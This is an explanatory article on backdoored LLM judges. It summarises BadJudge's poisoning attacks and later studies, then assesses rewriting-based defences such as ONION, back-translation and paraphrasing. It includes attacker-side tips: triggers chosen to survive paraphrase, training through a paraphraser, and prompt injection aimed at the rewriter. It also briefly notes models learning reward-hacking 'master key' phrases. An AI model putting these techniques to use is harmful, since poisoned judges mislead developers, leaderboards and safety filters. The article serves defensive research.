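# Defending poisoned LLM judges by rewriting inputs, using several judges and merging weights

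## LLM judges and how a hidden trigger gets into one

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use one when human grading would be too slow or too expensive. The judge receives a question, an answer to it (the candidate text) and usually a rubric, and it returns a verdict, often with a few sentences of feedback. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of security research by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), represents the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the text or texts being evaluated, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and R is the verdict. A pointwise judge gives a single text a score, for example from 1 to 5, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two texts. Some judges rank longer lists, as rerankers in document search do.

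Other systems rely on these verdicts. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval rank chat models by a judge's assessment of their answers. Content filters, often called guardrails, are judges with two possible verdicts, safe and unsafe. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the judge's score can be the reward. Arunkumar and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, point out that such training inherits every error of the verifier that supplies the reward, and that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far the verifier departs from the true objective. The trained model inherits planted errors in the same way. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how an attacker could slip a few examples into a reward model's training data so that a trigger phrase earns a manipulated reward. A language model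 trained on that reward then absorbs the effect of the phrase.

### A backdoor in a judge

A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker has to change very little. A school principal asks how to handle two mathematics teachers who quarrel in public. The answer in the training data is decent but thin, and its feedback includes the comment that "it lacks the depth of a score 5 response". The attacker puts the meaningless word "cf" in front of the answer and changes the score to 5 but leaves the feedback as it was, so the training example now pairs a critical comment with full marks.

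A judge trained on enough examples of this kind learns to give a 5 to text containing "cf" and grades other text normally. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the general method as training on clean pairs (x, y) and poisoned pairs (g(x, t), y\*), where g inserts the trigger t into the input and y\* is the response the attacker wants. The resulting model looks normal until t appears. A rare word makes a good trigger because honest text almost never contains it and so almost never sets off the backdoor.

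Tong and colleagues also tried two triggers that are not words. For the style trigger, a paraphrasing model rewrote the whole answer in the style of the Bible. For the syntax trigger, another model rewrote the sentences in an uncommon structure that opens with a subordinate clause. Both are meant to be less conspicuous than "cf", but their own samples cast doubt on this. In the Bible version, the advice to the principal ends by urging the teachers to put on the whole armour of God, and the syntax version is barely coherent. An attacker in 2026 would have much better paraphrasing models.

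### The BadJudge experiment

The judge in the main experiment was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a narrower dataset of 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, which is designed for training pointwise judges. Each example contains an instruction, a response, a reference answer that would score 5, a rubric, written feedback and a score from 1 to 5, with the scores evenly distributed. The researchers poisoned 10% of these examples.

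The attack needs a second model, the one under evaluation, which the attacker here owns and wants to look better than it is. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on 100,000 chat conversations, each with the trigger added, so that the model includes the trigger in every answer, whatever the question. They checked this by hand. For the test, they gave this model 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chat models, and the judge scored its answers. The trigger reaches the judge through those answers, so nobody using the judge has to type anything unusual.

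We can reasonably assume that an attacker controls their own model, but access to the judge is harder to get. Tong and colleagues distinguish three levels of access by what the attacker can choose.

- Web poisoning: the attacker posts triggered text online and hopes that a crawler collects it. Other people assign the scores, but the attacker can guess that a very good answer will get a 5. The experiment imitates this by inserting the trigger only into answers that already had the top score.
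- Malicious annotator: the attacker writes examples and scores them too, without deciding which ones end up in the training set. The experiment takes random examples, inserts the trigger and sets every score to 5.
- Poisoned weights: the attacker trains the judge and uploads the finished model for others to download. The experiment poisons only examples that did not already have a 5, so that the trigger alone can account for the new score. Tong and colleagues call this full access.

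The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the verdict the attacker wants, in this case the share of the 80 answers that score a 5. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the judge's verdict matches a reference verdict, here from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Only exact matches counted, so if the reference gave a 1, a 2 from the judge was as much a miss as a 5. If J is the judge, G the reference, ỹ a triggered answer, y a clean one and s\* the attacker's target, the attack success rate is the average of 1[J(ỹ) = s\*] and clean accuracy is the average of 1[J(y) = G(y)], where 1[...] is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not.

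The table gives the results of Tong and colleagues for the pointwise judge. Clean accuracy before poisoning was 42.5% throughout.

| Access | Trigger | Mean score, clean → poisoned judge | Share of top scores, clean → poisoned judge | Clean accuracy after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | "cf" | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.3% | 55.0% |
| Web poisoning | style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
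| Web poisoning | syntax | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
| Malicious annotator | "cf" | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Malicious annotator | style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Malicious annotator | syntax | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Poisoned weights | "cf" | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Poisoned weights | style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Poisoned weights | syntax | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

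With poisoned weights and the trigger "cf", the mean score rises from 1.5 to 4.9, and 93.8% of the answers (75 out of 80) get a 5, where the clean judge gave no 5s. Web poisoning has a much smaller effect. "cf" raises the mean by one point and only one answer gets a 5, while the other two triggers have no effect. The "20% score inflation" in the paper's abstract appears to be that one point on a five-point scale. A plausible explanation for the weak effect is that the triggered examples were already good answers, so the judge could learn to predict their 5s from quality without relying much on the trigger.

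Tong and colleagues conclude that attacks become more severe as the attacker gains access. This holds for the rare-word and syntax triggers but not for the Bible style, where the annotator gets 85.0% and the attacker with full access only 62.5%. Some of this may be noise. The table's rows should differ only in how the attacker later poisons the judge, yet the clean judge's mean score for Bible-style answers varies between 1.55 and 2.38 from row to row, and its share of top scores between 0% and 13.8%. Gaps of that size elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the jump from 0% to 93.8% is too large to be explained by this noise.

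With full access, poisoning 1% of the training data, or about 1,000 examples, is enough for the attack to work. The success rate at that level is 81.2% in the main text and 76.3% in the appendix's detailed table, with a mean score of around 4.5 in both. At 5% poisoning, success reaches 95.0%. The attack looks less stealthy in the same appendix table, where clean accuracy fell from 45.0% to 22.5% at 1% poisoning, than in the main text, which mentions a drop of about five points. A buyer who tested the judge before using it might notice the larger drop.

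The attack also works on judges built on other base models. With "cf" as the trigger and full access, it succeeded on 90.0% of answers for a judge built on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and on 78.8% for one built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The trigger can also be placed outside the candidate's answer. It worked 60.0% of the time in the instruction and 67.5% in the rubric, and a defense that changes only the answer would not remove it from either place.

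### Success against the natural rate

A top score doesn't by itself prove that the trigger worked, since good answers get top scores too. This hardly matters in the pointwise experiment, because the candidate model was weak and the clean judge almost never gave it a 5. In other experiments in the same paper, it does affect how to interpret the results.

Tong and colleagues also used the attack to lower a competitor's scores. The competitor unwittingly downloads weights that make its model emit the trigger, and the poisoned judge is meant to respond to the trigger with a 1, the lowest score. With full access and the syntax trigger, the judge gave every answer a 1. But the clean judge had already given a 1 to 68.8% of the answers, so the backdoor added about 31 percentage points. With web poisoning and the trigger "cf", the share of answers given a 1 fell from 68.8% to 45.0% after the attack.

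The guardrail experiment needs the same correction. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a small Llama content filter, which then passed 82.9% of unsafe prompts, compared with 45.0% without the backdoor. If the prompts that passed before still did, the backdoor let through about 69% of the unsafe prompts the filter would otherwise have blocked. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The correction makes little difference for a document reranker based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, because the poisoned document ranked first for only 0.7% of queries before the attack and for 96.9% after it.

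A pairwise judge must pick one of two answers, so a candidate model has a baseline win rate even without an attack. Tong and colleagues compared their candidate with Google's Gemma-9b-it, and clean judges preferred the candidate in 19% to 28% of comparisons. With the trigger "cf" and full access, the poisoned judge preferred it in 95.0%, and in a separate test 1% poisoning was enough to reach 98.8%. Under the same full access, the candidate won only 10.0% of comparisons with the style trigger and 6.3% with the syntax trigger, less than with no attack. The successful attack was not well hidden, because clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, and random guessing between two answers would agree with the reference about half the time.

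Later papers build the correction into their measurements. One target in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) is a vulnerability checker that the attacker wants to answer "safe" on command. The paper reports both the attack success rate and a false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that produce the attacker's output anyway. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) goes further by excluding pairs of answers that the reward model already gets wrong. It then compares each remaining pair with and without the trigger and counts only reversals of the model's preference.

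Even a reversal can mislead if the trigger is a style, because clean judges also react to style. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an attack on judges that have no backdoor. The attack searches for stylistic edits that raise an answer's score without changing its meaning. It succeeded more than 65% of the time and raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale. A test for a style backdoor therefore has to give the same rewritten answers to a clean judge too.

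A clean accuracy of 42.5% doesn't necessarily mean that an unpoisoned judge is poor, because exact agreement on a five-point scale is a strict test. Some judges give higher scores than others, so two judges can rank answers in nearly the same order and still seldom give the same score. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), five judge models used the same prompt to rate the harmfulness of the same 330 responses from 1 to 5. The mean was about 3.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.17 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

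The small sample is a bigger problem. With 80 prompts, a rate of 42.5% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, which may be why clean accuracy in the table sometimes rises after poisoning, in one case by 12.5 points. Tong and colleagues report an average change of −2.6 points across their settings, with a standard deviation of 9.8. These results therefore can't show whether an attack or a defense lowers accuracy by five points.

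### What later studies confirm and revise

Of the 45 studies that Al Masoud and colleagues selected from 863, *BadJudge* is the only one that plants a backdoor in the judge itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to a second test in *AutoBackdoor*, with a considerably milder attack. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as an automated peer reviewer, first on papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then on poisoned reviews. The trigger was a bland sentence, "This study constitutes an important milestone within this domain of research", and the target verdict was "strong accept". On 100 test papers, the attack succeeded 8% of the time at 10% poisoning and 56% at 50% poisoning. When they skipped the clean training and taught reviewing and the backdoor together, the success rate stayed below 23% even at 50% poisoning. Further fine-tuning on new, clean reviews reduced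 the success rate to 0% at every poisoning rate.

Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger is less effective in a long paper. This is plausible because equally natural triggers, such as "fast food", worked in about 80% to 90% of cases at 10% poisoning against models that answer short questions. Their training budget of one million tokens may also have weakened the trigger, since full papers use it up quickly. Whatever the cause, the *BadJudge* figures for short chat answers should not be applied to judges of long documents.

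Low poisoning rates also work against models similar to judges. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that a safety classifier missed 87% of unsafe queries after an attacker poisoned 1% of its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, has a test case in which a backdoor makes a model label harmful prompts as safe.

Web poisoning was the weakest form of the original attack, but it now looks more serious. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on a corpus with 0.1% poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The largest, with four billion parameters, still executed the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered cases, and success grew with model size. That figure can't be applied to judges, because these models are agents, but the result makes the top three rows of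 the table less reassuring. The web attacker in *BadJudge* could only add the trigger to good answers that other people had scored truthfully. Someone who writes whole documents for a pretraining corpus can presumably also write what should follow the trigger.

Tong and colleagues called the poisoned-weights setting impractical, but here too later evidence suggests otherwise. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat poisoned datasets and model checkpoints as a supply-chain threat to coding agents. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can plant in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, with no poisoned training data, and adds that frontier agents can find the anomalous edits. On the candidate model's side, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) shows that models can learn to work an ordinary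 word such as "dormant" or "innate" into their own answers as a trigger, so an attacker who can arrange this does not need a conspicuous one like "cf".

### Where the defenses intervene

The attack fails if the trigger is removed from the text, if the weights no longer link the trigger to a high score, or if the poisoned judge's score does not decide the verdict. In rewriting, the defender paraphrases or normalizes the candidate text before scoring, hoping the trigger does not survive. The defender does not need to know the trigger, which helps because the detectors Tong and colleagues tried either missed most triggers or also flagged most clean answers. In a panel, the poisoned judge still gives its 5, but judges without the same backdoor outvote it or hold the median down. In model merging, the defender averages the judge's weights with those of another model fine-tuned from the same base,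 which dilutes the association between trigger and score. For the pointwise judge with "cf" and full access, merging cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 0%. Merging is only possible for someone who has the weights, whereas rewriting and panels also work with a judge behind a commercial interface.

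## Rewriting the candidate text before it is scored

Rewriting works if it turns an answer with a trigger and the same answer without it into nearly the same text. If R is the rewriting step, x an honest answer and g(x, t) that answer with the trigger t inserted, the defender wants R(g(x, t)) ≈ R(x). A poisoned judge that receives only the output of R then has no trigger in its input. But R also has to keep whatever the judge is supposed to score, so a trigger hidden in that part survives the rewrite.

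Rewriting also spares the defender from having to search for the trigger, which often fails. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, searched for planted triggers in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with full access to its weights. The strings found activated the backdoor about 99% of the time, but the search recovered only about 17% of the true triggers, against a baseline of 14%. *ToxScreen* did better by testing some 24,000 vocabulary tokens one by one, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. However, it had added the trigger to the list beforehand, and testing single tokens cannot find a trigger that is a writing style.

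Researchers have tested rewriting mostly on text classifiers and on judges under prompt injection, where the candidate text contains commands or other manipulations but the judge has no backdoor. *BadJudge* reports figures for a poisoned judge, but they measure how often a detector flags a trigger, not how the score changes once the trigger is removed.

### Character and format normalization

The mildest method puts the text into a standard form. A script replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, deletes invisible characters, collapses repeated spaces and perhaps strips emojis, headings and bold type. This breaks triggers that depend on encoding or layout, such as a zero-width space or a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. Triggers made of ordinary letters, such as the word "cf" or the Bible style and unusual syntax from *BadJudge*, pass through unchanged.

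The step is still worth having because judges do react to surface characters. Al Masoud and colleagues describe the Emoji Attack, in which the attacker gets a model to scatter emojis through its own harmful answer before a judge evaluates it. Maloyan recommends normalization against prompts that encode their words as ASCII numbers or split them into pieces. Both methods got past layered filters in a 2024 competition, but neither they nor the Emoji Attack involves a backdoor.

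Even this much cleaning can damage legitimate text. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, planted backdoors in text classifiers built on Llama-3-8B and tried "$$" as one trigger. It worked in 53% to 56% of cases, while a rare word worked every time. A normalizer that deletes stray symbols would remove "$$", but those characters also mark displayed formulas in LaTeX, so a judge of mathematical answers would perform worse.

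### Retokenization

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common type of tokenizer starts with single letters and repeatedly merges neighboring pieces that often occur together. Retokenization skips some of these merges at random, so the judge receives the same text in smaller, less common tokens.

Randomly skipping tokenizer merges could separate a rare-word trigger from the token the judge learned to react to. But if a single merge builds "cf" and the defender skips each merge with probability 0.4, the judge would still see the word intact 60% of the time. A trigger sentence will almost always be split somewhere, but a judge that can still read the sentence can presumably still recognize it. Triggers based on style or syntax do not depend on token boundaries. The defender also needs control of the tokenizer. For a judge behind a commercial interface,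 inserting spaces or hyphens into words is a rough substitute.

The best evidence on retokenization comes from judges under prompt injection. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test framework, RobustJudge, and compares eight defenses on machine-translation answers. Retokenization left the lowest attack success rate, 16.8%, compared with about 60% without a defense. The paper counts an attack as successful if the score rises even slightly more than a change in the answer's quality would justify, so these rates are not comparable with the share of answers that get a 5 in *BadJudge*.

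Retokenization also kept only 29.7% of the judge's normal behavior, by Li and colleagues' measure of how well clean scores survive the defense. The low attack success may partly reflect a judge that can no longer score anything properly. When they weighted the remaining attack risk and the lost usefulness equally, retokenization came last, with a combined risk of 43.6%. Putting delimiters around the candidate text did not reduce attacks at all, but its combined risk was lower, at 33.9%, because it did not disrupt the scoring of honest answers.

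### Removing odd words

ONION, a method from 2020, deletes words that make a text less predictable. A small language model, usually GPT-2, computes the perplexity of the text, which is high when the words are hard to guess from those before them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁))

Here n is the number of words and P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each word. (In practice GPT-2 works on tokens.) ONION computes the perplexity p₀ of the full text, then the perplexity pᵢ of the text without word i, for each word in turn. The word's score is fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, and ONION deletes the word if fᵢ is above a threshold t that the defender chooses.

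If GPT-2 gives "cf" a probability of 1 in 50,000 and every other word in "The cf teachers should talk in private first." a probability of 1 in 50, the sentence has a perplexity of about 119. This example ignores the effect of "cf" on its neighbors. Removing "cf" lowers the perplexity to 50, so "cf" gets a score of 69. Removing "first" instead raises the perplexity to about 134, because "cf" then has more weight in the average, so "first" gets a negative score. Any threshold between 0 and 69 deletes only "cf".

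The same calculation works poorly on long answers. Among 300 ordinary words, "cf" raises the perplexity only from 50 to about 51.2, a score of 1.2. A threshold low enough to flag it will also flag many names and technical terms. The defender can instead run ONION one sentence at a time, but GPT-2 then has less context for each word and will assign low probabilities to more of them.

This method works best when the trigger is a single rare word. An inserted sentence is harder to remove because it is fluent in itself, and removing one of its words does not make the others more predictable. Deleting a word or two may not be enough anyway, because part of a trigger sentence can still activate the backdoor, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BADLLM-TG*. A style or syntax trigger has no particular word to remove.

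The results on text classifiers fit this. Arora, He and colleagues (*Here's a Free Lunch*, 2024) and Zhang and colleagues both used ONION as a baseline on poisoned BERT models. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after ONION on SST-2 (film reviews, positive or negative) and AG News (news stories by topic).

| Trigger | Arora and colleagues, SST-2 | Arora and colleagues, AG News | Zhang and colleagues, SST-2 | Zhang and colleagues, AG News |
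|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 → 57.7 | 99.9 → 31.7 | 95.9 → 19.4 | 83.6 → 6.8 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 → 99.8 | 99.7 → 54.4 | 99.2 → 86.8 | 100 → 81.6 |
| Bible style | not tested | not tested | 70.1 → 71.1 | 99.8 → 92.8 |
| Syntax | 95.7 → 94.4 | 99.8 → 95.1 | 94.6 → 94.8 | 93.6 → 96.5 |
| Synonym swaps | 97.9 → 85.1 | 99.4 → 75.4 | not tested | not tested |

On two other datasets, one of offensive posts and one of question-answer pairs, Arora and colleagues found that at least 98% of inserted-sentence and syntax attacks still succeeded after ONION. Much of this success on the offensive posts would have occurred without the backdoor, because an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's label to 58.3% of the syntax inputs and 39.3% of the inputs with the inserted sentence. On the other three datasets, the unpoisoned model gave that label to at most 17% of either kind of input,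 so the backdoor caused nearly all of the success that remained after ONION.

The two studies disagree about rare words, probably because their attacks differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a trigger of one rare word, while Arora and colleagues inserted several at random positions. If one word is enough to activate the backdoor, ONION has to find them all. If it misses a single word about 20% of the time, it will miss at least one of four almost 60% of the time. An attacker who expects ONION can therefore repeat the trigger to make the backdoor more likely to survive.

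Tong and colleagues ran ONION on the answers sent to their poisoned judge, but used it to flag suspicious answers instead of deleting words from them. They adapted backdoor keyword identification (BKI) in the same way. BKI measures how abruptly each word changes the model's internal activations, adds up these changes for each word over the whole test set, and picks out the words with the largest totals. The table gives the share of answers each detector flagged.

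| Trigger in the answer | ONION, triggered | ONION, clean | BKI, triggered | BKI, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 93.75% | 82.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Bible style | 81.25% | 81.25% | 0% | 20% |
| Syntax | 78.75% | 81.25% | 52.5% | 20% |

ONION flags nearly everything, so its flags don't help distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones when the trigger is a style or syntax. This is probably because chat answers are long. If one suspicious word is enough to flag a 200-word answer, false alarms on just under 1% of words would flag more than 80% of clean answers. BKI flags fewer answers but misses the trigger "cf" completely, even though it was designed to catch fixed rare words.

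These figures are less informative about ONION as a rewriting method. After a false alarm, a detector rejects the whole answer but a rewriter deletes only one word, so the 82.5% false-alarm rate matters less for rewriting. The 93.75% is the share of triggered answers that ONION flagged, which may be higher than the share from which it would have removed the trigger. ONION flagged most clean answers for other words, and in many triggered answers it may have flagged one of those words and missed "cf". Tong and colleagues do not report what the judge would have scored after deletion, so it is unknown whether rewriting with ONION protects judges.

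ONION measures how odd a word is, but the defender needs to know how much the word affects the judge's score. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a baseline called Deletion that comes closer to measuring this, by removing words from the input one at a time and checking how much the suspect model's response changes. If a judge gives a 5 only because of "cf", removing that word should lower the score sharply, while removing any other word should change little. Deletion can also flag inputs that have no trigger, because removing the key word from an ordinary prompt changes the response too. This should happen less with long chat answers, since few single words decide their grade. But a 300-word answer needs 300 extra calls to the judge, and Deletion would still miss a trigger spread over every sentence.

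### Translation and back

Back-translation translates the text into another language and then back into the original. It changes more of the text than ONION does because it rewords every sentence, and it doesn't require deciding which words are suspicious. *Probe before You Talk* describes a version that uses Google Translate to translate the text into German and back in order to detect triggers. The defender compares the model's responses to the original and back-translated text using an automatic similarity measure, and treats a large difference as a sign of a trigger. The method assumes that back-translation removes triggers and preserves the meaning of clean text.

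The comparison would be even simpler for a judge. An answer that scores 5 in its original wording and 2 after translation should be checked, and the defender can use the second score until then. Some legitimate answers will also lose points, so the defender would first have to find out how large a drop is normal.

Whether the assumption about triggers holds depends on the trigger. A translation system may drop a meaningless string or copy it, as it does with names and product codes. The trigger "cf" looks like the abbreviation "cf.", which has a standard German equivalent, "vgl.", so translating back could easily restore it. An inserted sentence has a meaning, so it comes back in similar or sometimes identical words. Translation probably modernizes archaic vocabulary. The syntax trigger, a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, is more likely to survive, since German allows the same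 order and a translator has no reason to change it.

### Paraphrase by another model

A paraphrasing model can change the wording more than a translator can, and the defender can tell it what to change. Tong and colleagues argued against paraphrasing for judges because a judge is supposed to assess style as well as content, but they did not test it. The clearest measurement comes from the text classifiers in *Merge Hijacking*.

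Yuan and colleagues poisoned one model, merged it with two clean ones and used the result for three tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a tweet is hateful. The trigger was the word "MG" at a random position, and the target output was "merging". They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite each input, using a prompt that asked only for a paraphrase. Attack success fell from 100% on all three tasks to 39.4%, 38.4% and 45.0%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two points. A working classifier would almost never output "merging", so practically all of the remaining attack successes are due to the backdoor.

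The two printed examples suggest why it is not lower. In the first, "MG" is in the middle of a list of US Supreme Court judges, and GPT-3.5 leaves it out. In the second, the input includes an instruction to reply with MG "equivalent" or "not equivalent", and the paraphrase keeps "MG" in place. GPT-3.5 may have treated it as part of the required reply. A paraphraser told to preserve meaning will keep a string that might mean something, so an attacker would do best to put a rare-word trigger next to text that has to stay unchanged.

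For a judge, the share of triggers that survive could be lower or higher than 40%. In the second example, the trigger is in the task instruction, which a judge's operator writes and does not need to paraphrase. If many of the surviving triggers were in instructions, the rate for candidate text would be lower. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and its prompt did not mention meaningless words. A current model told to remove them would surely do better on "MG" or "cf". But chat answers are much longer than these inputs and have more places where a trigger looks as if it belongs, and an attacker can repeat the trigger.

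If paraphrasing misses some triggers, a poisoned judge can still put the attacker's model well ahead of an honest one of the same quality on a leaderboard. Suppose "cf" survived in 40% of the answers sent to the judge in *BadJudge*, and that the judge gave those answers its usual average of 4.9 and the rest 1.5. The attacker's model would average about 2.9, nearly double the 1.5 it would get without the trigger, even though paraphrasing had removed most of the triggers.

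Rewriting is also slow. Yuan and colleagues needed 241,000 tokens and 288 minutes to rewrite 3,000 short texts, or almost six seconds each. Running the requests in parallel would address the delay but not the number of tokens, which would be higher for a judge of chat answers because these are several times as long and a pairwise judge needs both answers rewritten.

### Does a plain style erase a style trigger?

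The attacker in *BadJudge* makes the style and syntax triggers with a paraphrasing model, so it seems the defender could undo them with another. If the second model rewrites every answer in plain modern English, the Bible style disappears, and the wording no longer distinguishes the attacker's answers from anyone else's. This is a good argument because the defender does not need to know which style is the trigger, and because rewriting applies to exactly the triggers that ONION cannot remove.

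The rewriting defence depends on the paraphraser imposing its own style, which a bare request for a paraphrase does not guarantee. A model given a formal text will tend to return a formal text, so the defender should name the style and ask for ordinary sentence order.

Writing an answer in a particular style also adds content. In plain English, the Bible-style answer to the school principal would still contain religious advice that the original did not have. If the judge learned to associate the 5 with religious language in general, which is quite possible after thousands of examples, it might still give the plain version a 5. The paraphraser could only prevent this by deleting part of the answer's content.

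An attacker who knows which paraphraser is used could make the paraphraser's default style the trigger. The defense would then add the trigger to every answer it rewrote. All the models would get a 5, so the attacker's model would gain no lead over its competitors, but the judge would be useless and the defense would seem to be the cause. The attacker would benefit more from a trigger built on features that paraphrasers usually keep, such as the order of the points, the number of examples and the approximate length. A judge could learn to react to an unusual combination of these.

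Paraphrasing should break syntax triggers more easily than content triggers but less easily than vocabulary triggers. A paraphraser that merges and splits sentences will destroy the pattern in many places, but a long answer contains it dozens of times. Nobody has established how many instances of the pattern must survive for the poisoned judge to give a 5. Testing this with Tong and colleagues' setup would take only 80 paraphrased answers per trigger, scored by the poisoned judge and a clean one. The plain-style argument is plausible for judges but still unproven.

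### Triggers made of meaning

A good paraphrase preserves the topic of a text and the people it mentions, so rewriting doesn't remove a trigger that is a topic or a person. *ToxScreen* includes several such triggers. In one group of models, the trigger is a famous person: the model writes negatively about that person whenever the conversation turns to them, and no special word has to appear. Across six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 55% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% on inputs without the person. These are chat models, but the equivalent in a judge would be giving full marks to any answer that mentions a certain company.

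Another trigger in *ToxScreen* shows that a model can learn the idea behind a set of phrases. The researchers trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and tested them on "Joe Biden", which never occurs in the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. A paraphraser that replaces one name for a politician with another would not stop such a backdoor. Replacing names with placeholders like "Person A" might work if the rest of the text does not reveal who the person is.

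Triggers based on meaning also have drawbacks for the attacker, however. The attack in *BadJudge* requires the trigger in every answer, and an explanation of a sorting algorithm that mentions Joe Biden will look strange to any human reader. Because the backdoor also responds to other politicians, competitors' answers would set it off by accident, and the operator might notice. Such triggers suit attackers whose texts already share a subject, such as a company that wants good scores for answers recommending its products.

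A trigger that varies from one text to the next avoids some of these problems. Because defenders can find and remove fixed triggers, *AdvBDGen* (2024) trains a generator that writes a different one to suit each prompt. It plants backdoors in chat models during alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and harmless, and the same triggers also work on models other than the one they were made for. A filter that looks for a repeated string would miss these triggers. A paraphraser might still remove them, since a trigger that varies does not necessarily survive rewriting.

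An attacker who expects paraphrasing can prepare for it more directly by inserting the trigger into their poisoned examples, paraphrasing them with a popular model and training the judge on the result. The judge then learns to respond to whatever traces of the trigger survive. If none survive, the attacker finds out before releasing the weights and tries another trigger. This also works when the trigger is an ordinary word like "dormant" that a candidate model works into its answers. Paraphrasing may change the word to "inactive", but a judge trained on both versions would respond to both.

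Some attacks without a backdoor survive rewriting for a similar reason. Al Masoud and colleagues describe "master keys", nearly empty phrases for opening a piece of reasoning, which some judges reward as if the reasoning had followed. These phrases are still nearly empty openings after they are paraphrased. Models have also learned to produce them during reinforcement learning, without help from an attacker.

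### Text that gives the paraphraser instructions

The paraphraser is a language model that reads text written by the attacker, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection. The candidate text can include an instruction to begin any rewritten version with "cf", or to keep a certain paragraph word for word. If the paraphraser follows the instruction, it passes the poisoned judge the trigger it was supposed to remove. It may even leave out the instruction, so that nothing in the judge's input looks suspicious. A milder failure can occur without an attacker, when the paraphraser answers a question in the candidate text instead of paraphrasing it.

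The prompt can mark the candidate text as data and tell the paraphraser to ignore any commands in it, but similar measures did not protect judges in the RobustJudge experiments. Li and colleagues tried delimiters around the candidate text, a reminder of the task after it and an explicit warning in the prompt. Attack success stayed between 61% and 64%, slightly above the rate without any defense. A paraphraser also has to separate the text from its task, and there is no reason to expect it to do much better with the same kind of model.

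Screening the text with a second language model worked better, cutting attack success to 27.3%, but the screening model accepted only two thirds of the honest answers. None of these attackers knew which defense they faced. An attacker who did could search for wording that gets through without much difficulty. Maloyan's attack on judges evolves its text through small token changes and whole paraphrases. With access only to the judge's outputs, it succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B. Text that still works after many rewordings in the search is more likely to work after the defense rewrites it.

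A trigger can survive rewriting even when the attacker does not instruct the rewriter to keep it, because a faithful paraphrase should leave quotations, names, formulas and program code unchanged. In an answer about programming, for example, the trigger "cf" can be a variable name, and a rewriter that changed variable names would risk breaking the program. A defender can rename variables consistently with an ordinary script, which ignores any instructions in the text. For prose, a dedicated translation system that does not follow instructions is safer against injected commands than a chat model, but it will also copy a strange word that a chat model could have been told to drop.

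## What rewriting does to the accuracy of the scores

Removing the trigger is of little use if honest answers then get the wrong scores. Tong and colleagues object to editing the candidate text for this reason. One of the main reasons to use an LLM judge is that it can assess style, which simpler measures, such as counting the phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, miss. A defense that changes the style can therefore lower an honest candidate's score, which Tong and colleagues consider unethical. They conclude that paraphrasing and word substitution are unsuitable for judges, but they did not test paraphrasing, so they have no figure for how much it would reduce accuracy.

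Their samples of triggered text show how badly a paraphrase can go wrong. The original answer to the school principal recommends combining a traditional approach to mathematics with a concept-driven one. The syntax version recommends "a mixture of both traditional and traditional approaches", which loses the main advice. In the Bible version, the principal wants the teachers to blend "their doctrine with mine", which is a different compromise. Current models rarely make such obvious errors, but their rewrites can still change a verdict in ways that are harder to notice.

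### How a rewrite changes a verdict

Rewriting reduces accuracy most directly when the rubric rewards the style that the paraphraser removes. If the task was to write a limerick or comfort a grieving customer, a version in plain, neutral prose fails, even if the original was excellent.

A paraphraser usually improves weak writing. It corrects the grammar, puts the steps in order and may fix a wrong number without being instructed to. A candidate that wrote badly then gets credit for these improvements, which raises its score relative to a candidate that wrote well.

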